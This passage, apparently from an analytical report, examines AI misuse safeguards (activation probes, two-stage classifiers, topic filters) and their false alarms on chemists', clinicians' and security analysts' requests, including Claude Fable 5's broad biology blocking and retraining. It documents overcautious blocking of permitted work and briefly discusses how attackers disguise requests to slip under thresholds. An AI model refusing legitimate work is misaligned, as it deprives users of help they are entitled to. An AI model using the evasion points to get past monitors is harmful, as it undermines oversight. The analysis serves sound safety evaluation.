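Suppose the probe escalates 60% of chemists' questions, an invented figure. If one in 110 of those ends in a flag, the flag rate for chemists is 0.55%. If one in ten does, the rate is 6%. The paper doesn't report, for any profession, what share of questions is escalated or what share of those is flagged. If chemists sent only a small share of all questions, the overall flag rate of 0.05% would be nearly the same in either case.

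Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. That share includes correct alarms, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the first-generation system, which refused 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that version is about a third.

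### Did the probe increase refusals?

The two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036% of production traffic, while the final system, with a probe, refused 0.050%. The difference is 14 refusals per 100,000 requests, a 39% increase. This would fit the finding that the probe flags more benign science, but the two rates may not come from comparable traffic.

The researchers built the earlier system to guard Claude Opus 4 and the final one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people may use those models for different work. According to an appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but the main text gives the final system's rate for a whole month. The final system also ran without blocking anyone. If a system blocks users, they may give up or rephrase the request and set off another alarm, and either response changes the rate.

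Thresholds matter too. The earlier system's second classifier would have refused 0.1% of WildChat by itself, but the paper doesn't say how the team set the final system's threshold. An operator could settle the question by running both systems on the same requests, without acting on their decisions, and comparing which requests each one flags by profession.

The clearest benefit of the final system is that it used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier one. It may also be more resistant to attack, but the counts are small. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. It is therefore uncertain how much protection the extra refusals, if real, added.

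### Google DeepMind's results

Kramár and colleagues paired their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge whether a request was a cyberattack. They varied the probe's two thresholds independently to find the pairs with the lowest error at each cost. The best combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

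The advantage is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the best combinations by comparing test results across thresholds, which tends to overstate how well those combinations perform. The paper also gives two figures for how much the best combination sends to Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix.

More importantly for analysts, it gives no false-alarm rate on hard negatives for any combination. The weighted error gives hard negatives the smallest weight, so it can improve without any benefit to analysts. The separate classifiers' results put only wide limits on a combination's false alarms. If the probe flagged 10 of 149 short hard negatives and Flash flagged 21, a combination whose two thresholds lie on either side of the probe's original one could flag anywhere from none to 31. A rule requiring both alarms could flag at most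 10.

Flash, the costlier classifier, was better than the probe on ordinary coding prompts but worse on security professionals' requests, so the costlier classifier isn't always better, as people who argue for a second check usually assume. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates. A likelihood ratio is the share of attacks a classifier flags divided by the share of allowed requests it flags, so a ratio of 10 means that an attack is ten times as likely to be flagged as an allowed request.

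| Classifier | Short attacks vs ordinary prompts | Short attacks vs short hard negatives | Multi-turn attacks vs multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 131 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Flash (text) | 305 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Pro (text) | 420 | 12.5 | 6.0 |

A flag from Flash is strong evidence of misuse when the request is an ordinary coding task, but much weaker evidence when it is an analyst's question. The hard-negative ratios come from small samples, so their order could change with more data. But these results give no reason to expect Flash to classify analysts' requests more accurately than the probe.

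Kramár and colleagues recommend Flash over the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second judge because it gave a lower weighted error at every cost level. An operator mainly concerned about analysts might choose differently, since Pro's ratio on short hard negatives is about twice Flash's. The researchers also found that sending Flash more requests eventually raised the overall error, so the best system left many decisions to the probe.

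### When a weaker judge still helps

A second classifier can be worse than the first and still remove false alarms if it makes different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated tools for testing computer systems, explains that if a request is blocked only when both classifiers flag it, and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. On short hard negatives, the probe's ratio of 13.6 and Flash's 6.5 would give a combined ratio of 88.

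The table shows the effect on the earlier example of a million requests, with all 10,000 professional requests again treated as hard negatives. The last column assumes that Flash repeats the probe's verdict on half of the escalated requests and judges the other half independently.

| Alarms | Probe alone | Both must alarm, independent errors | Both must alarm, Flash repeats half |
|---|---|---|---|
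| On 989,900 ordinary requests | 6,929 | 21 | 3,475 |
| On 10,000 professional requests | 671 | 95 | 383 |
| On 100 misuse requests | 91 | 84 | 87 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 42% | 2.2% |

If the two checks make independent errors, the second check removes 86% of false alarms on professionals and nearly all of those on ordinary users. Professionals then receive 82% of the remaining false alarms, up from 9%. A user survey or an overall flag rate would show a large improvement, although one professional request in a hundred would still set off a false alarm. Adding the second check also means missing about seven more attacks.

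If Flash repeats half of the probe's verdicts, most of the improvement disappears. *Agentic Security* warns that two classifiers built from the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. In the Gemini study, Flash was both the second judge and the model whose activations the probe used. A trained probe and a prompted model work differently, so their mistakes may differ, but the study doesn't report how many hard negatives both flagged.

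An operator can measure how often the second classifier wrongly flags escalated requests by running it on allowed professional requests that the probe has escalated. The classifier's false-alarm rate on all professional requests is a poor substitute, since the escalated ones are likely to be the most alarming. Collecting enough escalated requests takes a large test set. If the probe escalated 6.71% of hard negatives, finding 100 escalated requests would take about 1,500 hard negatives. A lower escalation threshold would reduce that number.

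### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5 has two tiers, according to the system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. A fast classifier first determines only whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, checks the content for misuse. The card doesn't describe the classifier as a probe, so the classifier's results would not show how well probes perform.

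A topic filter is supposed to escalate every virologist's question. It passes harmful and legitimate biology requests alike, so escalation is no evidence of misuse among them (the likelihood ratio is about 1), and the reasoning model has to tell them apart on its own. This design takes more compute than a good probe would because it runs the reasoning model more often, but professionals benefit because a filter that only routes requests adds nothing to the final score. In Anthropic's weighted average, a probe that responds to the subject raises the final score even when the text classifier finds the request harmless.

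The second tier's accuracy on professional requests then matters even more. A reasoning model can apply a written policy to unfamiliar cases, but OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform models that reason from a policy. Larger models weren't always more accurate either. On one of two public moderation tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version, while GPT-5 led by about a point on the other. Both tests cover general moderation, so the models could rank differently on specialists' dual-use questions.

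Human review can follow the automated checks, and reviewers could correct some of the monitor's mistakes. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it combines reasoning-based detection with human reviewers and may suspend accounts for misuse.

OpenAI has also extended monitoring beyond biology to cybersecurity, where its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a conversation monitor among the safeguards. The more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. However, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations without the system-level safeguards, so the improvement reflects only the model's own behaviour. The classifiers around Astra could still raise a false alarm when a biologist or security analyst uses it.

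## Retraining a filter that blocks too much

A second classifier can't prevent alarms on professionals' requests if the operator's policy covers those requests, because both classifiers enforce the same policy. The operator has to narrow the policy and retrain the filter. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 with the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model when it came out that June.

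It is unclear whether this filter contains a misuse probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the cybersecurity safeguard is a two-stage check that starts with an activation probe. For biology, the card's overview of new safeguards and its summary of chemical and biological risks mention only "classifiers". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the post that announced the retraining, calls them "smaller, automated AI systems". That phrase could still include a probe, because Anthropic's launch post used a similar one, "separate AI systems", for all of Fable 5's classifiers, including the cybersecurity ones.

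The figures on the biology filter therefore come from a safeguard whose design is unknown. They are still useful evidence about a problem that probes share, because any classifier trained on examples labelled under an overly broad policy will reproduce that policy.

### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. When an alarm went off in Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude Opus model answered instead. According to the launch post, the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average.

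That figure is the share of sessions, not requests, that were flagged, and it counts correct flags as well as false alarms. It covers chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology. As with other overall flag rates, the rate could be much higher for a small group. For example, if only 2% of sessions concerned biology, the filter could have flagged all of them.

Users soon found out how broad the filter was. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), a Polish article that draws on tests by The Verge, lists questions that Fable 5 would not answer, on subjects including cell membranes, mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, hay fever, asthma drugs and antibiotic resistance. The model did answer questions about DNA and cancer. It also discussed some dangerous subjects much more readily, such as TNT and chlorine as a weapon, though not the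 nerve agent sarin.

The reports don't all agree. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said the word "cancer" set off the safeguard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so surrounding text could also explain some of the differences.

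One of the blocked professionals, Rob Patro, wanted help with programming, not biology. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and he wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the safeguard immediately rejected his detailed plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already used Opus models to convert several of his laboratory's other programs. A filter that responds to subject matter would likely make this mistake, because a plan for rewriting genomics software includes a lot of genomics content.

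Anthropic withdrew the model after the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and restored it about three weeks later, but the blocks continued. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected complaints from early July, including one about a question on open problems in cancer research. The notice users received described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". These complaints can't show how often the filter blocked legitimate questions, because people rarely post screenshots of questions that went through.

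### Anthropic's reasons

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In the launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is harmless and is used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

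The system card gives further evidence from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Six teams is a very small sample, and the task was beneficial. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

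These results are a reason to guard research-level help, but not to withhold an explanation of mitochondria that appears in school textbooks. Anthropic defended the wider block by saying that it did not yet have a more precise classifier, and that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, expected some benign requests to be blocked at first. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

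### A test with 120 exam questions

The only count of false alarms by subject comes from an informal test in June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so the test software didn't cause the blocks. The intervals below use the Wilson method.

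| Subject | Questions blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics combined | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The filter blocked questions such as one about natural selection in giraffes and a standard physical chemistry question about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

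The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many questions came from each subject. Most strikingly, the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, the field it was presumably meant to guard, but with 15 questions per subject this difference could be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten (*p* ≈ 0.10, Fisher's exact test). The gap between school biology and college medicine is harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ 0.006), although it is only one of several possible comparisons and the first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample.

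The test also measured the filter only as it was at the time, and Anthropic can change the filter at any time without changing the model. The test may have missed some alarms too, because it counted blocks that appeared as errors. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. If any flagged question went to Opus 4.8 instead of being blocked, the test would have counted it as answered.

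Whether the 43 blocks were false alarms depends on the policy. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so the filter worked as intended when it blocked all 15 school questions. Under that policy, the odd result is that four virology questions got through.

The computer-security row is the only one known to involve a system with an activation probe. Its result of 0 of 15 is encouraging for students, but exam questions are a weak test of this safeguard because Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Working analysts will probably get a different result, because the safeguard blocks some dual-use work on purpose. Anthropic warns on its help page of high fallback rates, even though Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks.

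### The safety margin

A diagram in Anthropic's post on the update arranges biology requests along a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research next to the harmful end. The safety margin lies between the dual-use requests and the clearly benign ones, and at launch it covered most of biology.

A lower threshold leaves a margin for attackers who reword their requests, but it also blocks more legitimate questions. Suppose a request for help in making a virus more dangerous gets a raw sum of 3, and an attacker lowers the sum to 1 by rewriting it as a homework question. A threshold of 2 misses the rewritten version. A threshold of 0 catches it, but also blocks every ordinary question with a sum between 0 and 2. The width of the margin depends on how far attackers can lower the sum, so a classifier that is harder to fool can have a narrower margin, which may mean fewer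 blocked questions from nurses and students.

Visible safeguards can lead to more false alarms, because they let attackers see which wordings work. Fable 5's biology fallbacks had been visible from the start, and in June Anthropic agreed to make the model's safeguard against helping rival AI developers visible too. In a post from its developer account, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said this would make the safeguard easier to evade and cause more false positives until the classifiers improved.

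Anthropic calls blocks inside the margin false positives, but they are deliberate, so they aren't false alarms as defined earlier. A classifier that blocks requests the policy allows needs better training, but greater accuracy won't unblock requests inside the margin, because the policy covers them. An operator that counts both kinds of block together won't know whether to retrain the classifier or change the policy.

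### The August update

Anthropic announced a narrower filter on 7 August, a day after introducing it on its own products, with the cloud platforms to follow. In the company's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic said that users should see far fewer fallbacks when interpreting lab results, asking about symptoms or studying biology, and that clinicians would get more help.

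The retrained filter continued to block dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic still did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to serve those researchers through verified access. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model would still refuse to explain human reproduction.

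The nurse's question about toxic doses shows how hard such a boundary is to write down. It is a clinical task, which the update was meant to allow, but it is also toxicology, which stayed blocked. The chemistry student's question about nerve agents is likewise both educational and toxicological. A written policy has to specify how to treat such cases one by one, or the people and models labeling the training data will label them inconsistently.

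Anthropic's account of the retraining is brief, but it amounts to a procedure that an operator could also follow for a probe.

| Step | What Anthropic reports | What a probe's operator would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the policy | Rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules on allowed and blocked content, with benign uses carved out in detail | Example requests on both sides of each new line |
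| Consult experts | Asked a range of specialists inside and outside the company for feedback | Working nurses, analysts and chemists, with a record of where they disagree |
| Produce new training data | Developed updated data based on the new rules | Fresh labels for old examples that the new rules now allow |
| Retrain | Retrained the classifier | A new threshold, because the scores will have shifted |
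| Recheck | Verified that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research, and allowed more benign uses | Miss rates and false-alarm rates for both versions on the same held-out requests |

The work took several weeks. Relabelling old examples is easy to overlook. If the June examples include school biology marked as blocked, and the developers only add new examples marked as allowed, the probe will be trained on contradictory labels for nearly identical questions and will score them somewhere between blocked and allowed. If the probe learns from another classifier's scores, as the one in Constitutional Classifiers++ did, the developers also need to retrain that classifier first.

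### What an 85% cut leaves open

Anthropic's post gives no miss rate for either version of the filter. It says the new one still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which would be true of a filter that misses one such request in a hundred and perhaps of one that misses one in ten. Without miss rates, the 85% reduction in alarms can't show how much the classifier improved, because any operator can get the same reduction by raising the threshold.

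The post describes two changes that would each reduce fallbacks, and both may well have happened. In the diagram, the boundary moves towards the harmful end, which by itself lets through more requests of every kind near the old boundary. The post also says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would reduce alarms on benign requests without adding misses.

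Suppose the June filter flagged 1,000 biology requests, and the August filter flags 150 of the same 1,000. How to interpret the drop depends on how many of the 1,000 should still be blocked under the new policy.

| Requests the new policy means to block | Fewest that the August filter can have missed | Allowed or margin requests still flagged in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 |
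| 300 | 150 | 0 |

If professional virology, toxicology and similar work made up less than 15% of the June fallbacks, the August filter could have cut fallbacks by 85% and still caught all of that work. If it made up 30%, the filter must have let at least half of it through. Anthropic's help page says that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries may fall back, which suggests that Fable 5 answers some of them. The page doesn't say whether Anthropic intends this.

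The 85% is also an average. A filter could reach the same figure by allowing nearly all questions about symptoms and school biology while still blocking as much of a toxicologist's work as it did before retraining.

By September, the help page listed three categories with the lowest false-positive rates: biology, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival models. That leaves cybersecurity with a higher rate than biology. The exam questions had shown the opposite in June. The page gives no numbers, though, and the biology rate could be very low even if the filter routinely blocks virologists' questions, as long as those blocks count as correct alarms.

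### Training on professionals' hard negatives

A rule that allows clinical questions changes a trained classifier only through the examples written or relabelled to reflect it. For a probe, the most useful examples are hard negatives from the professions concerned. Suppose the developers of the invented two-feature probe described earlier add many allowed requests from clinicians and pharmacists to its training data. Retraining lowers the weight on dangerous subject matter from 1.5 to 0.5, raises the weight on harmful purpose from 2 to 6, and changes the bias from −2 to −3.

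| Request | Subject value | Purpose value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's overdose question | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pharmacist's long question | 3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Openly harmful | 2 | 1.5 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Disguised | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Very well disguised | 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

With the new weights, a threshold of 0.5 allows both professionals' requests and still flags the disguised request, which no threshold could do before. But the very well disguised request now scores lower than the pharmacist's, so the probe misses it. The old probe flagged it at 0.5 only because it flagged everyone who raised the subject. Retraining to avoid flagging professionals is likely to add misses like this, and a test set of openly harmful requests would not reveal them.

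The new examples also need harmful counterparts. If the developers add 1,000 clinical questions that are all labeled as allowed, the probe can fit the labels by treating clinical vocabulary as a sign of safety, which helps an attacker who writes like a doctor. Including harmful requests with the same drug names and tone removes that shortcut.

The number of added examples matters too. In a standard linear probe, multiplying the harmless training examples by *k* without changing their content lowers every sum by about ln *k*. Tripling them lowers it by 1.1, so a request that scored 0.73 would score about 0.48. False alarms fall and misses rise, even though the probe is no better at telling requests apart. Developers should therefore reset the threshold after retraining and compare the two versions at the same miss rate.

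Published results suggest that training on hard negatives reduces a probe's false alarms, but they don't isolate the effect. Kramár and colleagues included security hard negatives in training, and their selected probe flagged a far smaller share of alarming but allowed requests than Wang and colleagues' probes, trained without any. The two studies used different models, prompts and thresholds, so the whole difference can't be attributed to hard negatives. Even with them, Kramár and colleagues' probe still raised more false alarms on security requests than on ordinary ones. A direct test would train the same probe with and without a profession's hard negatives, set both versions to the same miss rate, and compare their false alarms on new requests from that profession.

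Anthropic collects material for such training from users, who can report a mistaken block with a feedback command, a thumbs-down or, for API requests, an appeal form. It also keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Experts have to label the reports before they are used for training, because attackers can also report blocks as mistaken. Professionals who have given up on the model stop sending reports.

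Checking that the retrained filter still catches attacks takes a lot of data. Telling a 2% miss rate from a 4% one requires about 1,140 attacks for each version of the filter, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, though fewer may be enough if both versions score the same attacks. Some of the attacks should be new, written by people who have read the revised policy and are trying to disguise forbidden requests as uses it now allows.

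## Choosing what happens after an alarm, and what it costs users

Even a retrained probe will raise some false alarms, and how much they harm a professional depends on what the operator does next. An analyst may never notice an alarm that only adds a line to a log, but if an alarm suspends her account, she can lose a week's work. Milder responses also allow an attacker to get more help from the model.

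| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What a harmful user still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Some privacy | The full answer |
| Send it for review | Privacy, and time if the answer has to wait | The full answer if it doesn't wait, perhaps followed by a ban |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The stronger model's extra ability | Whatever the weaker model will answer |
| Refuse | The answer | Nothing from this request, but a chance to reword it |
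| End the conversation | The answer and the context built up so far | A fresh start in a new conversation |
| Restrict the account | All work with the model, and sometimes colleagues' work too | Access through another account or another company's model |

### From a log entry to a lost account

Logging doesn't delay the user, but the operator has to keep the conversation, and some users can't allow that. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. A hospital could likewise have to choose between exposing patient records and not using the model.

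If answers are sent without waiting for review, the burden of review falls mainly on the operator. In the earlier example of a million requests, the probe alone raised 7,691 alarms, of which 91 were correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 640 hours, or seven hours for each real attack. In most of the real attacks, the attacker would already have the answer by the time a reviewer read the conversation.

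Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse only if the danger comes from abilities the weaker model lacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. The switch does little to stop an attacker whose request GPT-5.2 can handle, unless GPT-5.2 refuses it.

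Falling back to another model can serve a legitimate user much better than refusing. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API), where flagged questions got no answer. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 and scored 79.7%, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions, the combined score would have been at least 93.8%. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, including the 222 refusals, so it gave 36 wrong answers. Opus 4.8 and the other two comparison models all got 215 of the 258 right, so Opus 4.8 must have got at least 179 of the refused questions right.

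The loss may be larger in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

A refusal does the least harm to a person who can rephrase the question or look up the answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that an autonomous security agent may be unable to do either. It could fail silently and leave a system exposed while reporting the job as complete.

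A refusal can also interrupt an answer partway through. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that some API customers may receive an error while an answer is still arriving. A medical answer cut off this way could give a nurse the usual dose of an antidote but not say which patients must not have it.

Operators can effectively end a conversation without intending to. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes security researchers whose harmless follow-up messages failed because of something earlier in the session, so they had to start over. An attacker can also start over, and probably loses less by doing so than a researcher who has spent hours on one piece of software.

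Restricting accounts affects more legitimate work than other responses to an alarm. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to its most cyber-capable models. The whole organisation can lose access unless it has given each user a separate identifier, which lets OpenAI restrict one person after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal within a seven-day period. A determined attacker may get around a restriction by opening new accounts, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did within days.

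### How small rates add up in long tasks

An AI agent repairing a large program may take hundreds of steps, each of which the safeguards check. If every check has the same probability *p* of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a task of *k* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

because (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* is the chance that all *k* checks pass.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
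|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.7% | 7% | 50% | 99.9% |

Anthropic's combined system of probe and text classifier has a flag rate of 0.05%, which includes correct alarms. Google DeepMind's selected probe, without a second check, has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts. Neither company measured its rate on the individual steps of an agent's task. To let 95% of 100-step tasks finish without interruption, an operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per step, or about 0.005% for 1,000-step tasks.

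The formula assumes that steps are independent, which is only roughly true because the steps of one task share the same files, vocabulary and earlier messages. Suppose the false-alarm rate averages 0.7% per step, but is 0.1% for the nine tasks in ten that are innocuous and 6.1% for the tenth, which involves malware. Over 100 steps, false alarms would interrupt about 19% of all tasks, much less than the 50% in the table, but more than 99% of the malware tasks. The formula can therefore overestimate interruptions for the average user and underestimate them for malware analysts.

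The harm from an interruption also depends on whether the user can resume the task. If every alarm forces a restart, and each step has an independent 0.7% chance of triggering one, a 100-step task takes about 146 steps on average. If a file that the task requires triggers the alarm, the agent will reach that file again after every restart and may never finish.

The same arithmetic applies to organisations whose employees share one account. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance per month of triggering an account-wide restriction, the organisation would have an 87% chance of losing access at least once that month. A separate identifier for each employee would confine most of that loss to the two or so people who triggered it.

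### Clinicians and patients

No published study appears to measure how often a deployed safeguard wrongly blocks clinicians' questions about overdoses, toxicology, opioids or other controlled drugs, or whether such blocks change patients' care. The closest evidence concerns general health questions and medical exams.

In June 2026, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Fable 5's web interface, each once and in a new conversation (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The safeguards sent 243 questions (48.6%, 95% interval 44–53%) to Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 had answered. Answers to another 21 broke off partway, and Fable 5 fully answered the remaining 236.

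| Kind of question | Sent to the weaker model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The table groups questions by medical field. The researchers also grouped them by type, and only 1 of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment went to the weaker model. That low rate may not apply to clinicians, because these questions often didn't name a disease and a clinician's usually would. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of a question's purpose from that of its vocabulary. In one pair, the safeguards rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, while Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure.

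These figures describe the complete safeguards in the model's first four days, when Anthropic was deliberately blocking most biology, so most of the blocks weren't false alarms. The researchers didn't record whether Opus 4.8 answered the rerouted questions, and they say they have no evidence about what users did next. The harm to patients could be close to zero if Opus 4.8 answered well. The 21 answers that were cut off partway are more worrying, because a reader may act on an incomplete answer.

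Okonkwo and colleagues found a much higher rate on a specialist's task. They gave Fable 5 lists of symptoms from 1,122 rare-disease cases and asked for the ten likeliest diagnoses. The API refused 1,115 cases (99.4%), while Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. The prompt cast the model as a decision-support system for a specialist physician. When the researchers removed this role and retried the 1,115 refused cases, Fable 5 answered only 104. They ran each version only once, so some of those answers may have come from random variation between attempts. Removing the role would rarely have helped a doctor whose request was blocked, but she could have switched to Opus 4.8.

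Some clinical tools refuse dangerous drug questions by design. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a decision-support system for clinics with few resources that refuses requests for lethal doses, doses of controlled drugs and sedatives, and several other kinds of dosing advice. It uses a word-based screen instead of a probe. To avoid blocking ordinary case notes, the screen blocks a message only if it detects both a request and a hazardous subject. A note that a patient received 500 mg of an antibiotic therefore passes. The screen made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but only 12 of these were meant to pass, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24%. The nurse's question about toxic doses might well count as a forbidden request here. The alarm would then be correct, but she would still have to find the answer elsewhere.

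Answering every overdose question would also be dangerous. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, found that people in distress often ask about methods of self-harm without describing their situation. The models tended to give neutral or even instructional answers, although they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. For such a user, the best response may be to say where to get urgent help and ask whether someone is in danger, which a nurse could answer in seconds. This response is not among the six in the table.

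The value of a blocked answer also depends on whether it would have been right. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of language models in addiction care, cites a study in which answers to real questions about drug use were at times misleading or potentially unsafe. Measuring the harm from false alarms would therefore require comparing what users did after a block with what they would have done after the answer, and refusal counts don't provide that comparison.

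### Security workers and the Opus 4.6 probes

The clearest warning from an operator that probes will inconvenience legitimate users concerns security work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, and announced new activation probes to detect cyber misuse. At first the probes were mainly meant to help Anthropic's safeguards team track misuse, but the company said it might also block traffic in real time, which it warned "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

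The warning is a forecast, and the announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the number of users blocked or the length of delays. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models, but this covers only refusals by the model itself, as with GPT-6 Astra.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day but delayed full API access as a precaution. Such a delay affects every API customer, while a probe mainly affects people whose work looks suspicious.

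Complaints followed within months. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users saw what they called a surge in false alarms after the release of Opus 4.7. The article attributes the false alarms to a classifier that enforces the company's usage policy, but does not identify the classifier as a probe. Like the complaints about Fable 5, these show that some people lost work, but not how often.

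There is even less evidence on delays. A security researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) regained access about three hours after a block by getting verified, and thought the block had been right. Other users may wait much longer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives review targets of two days for its basic tier and two weeks for the next tier, and says reviews for that second tier are running late.

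The best-documented case remains Hugging Face's response to the attack of July 2026. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company's staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the blocked requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, but doesn't say how long the blocks delayed the work. It used an open-weight model instead and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without any stolen credentials leaving its systems. The company adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A smaller firm without the hardware to run a large model might have lost far more.

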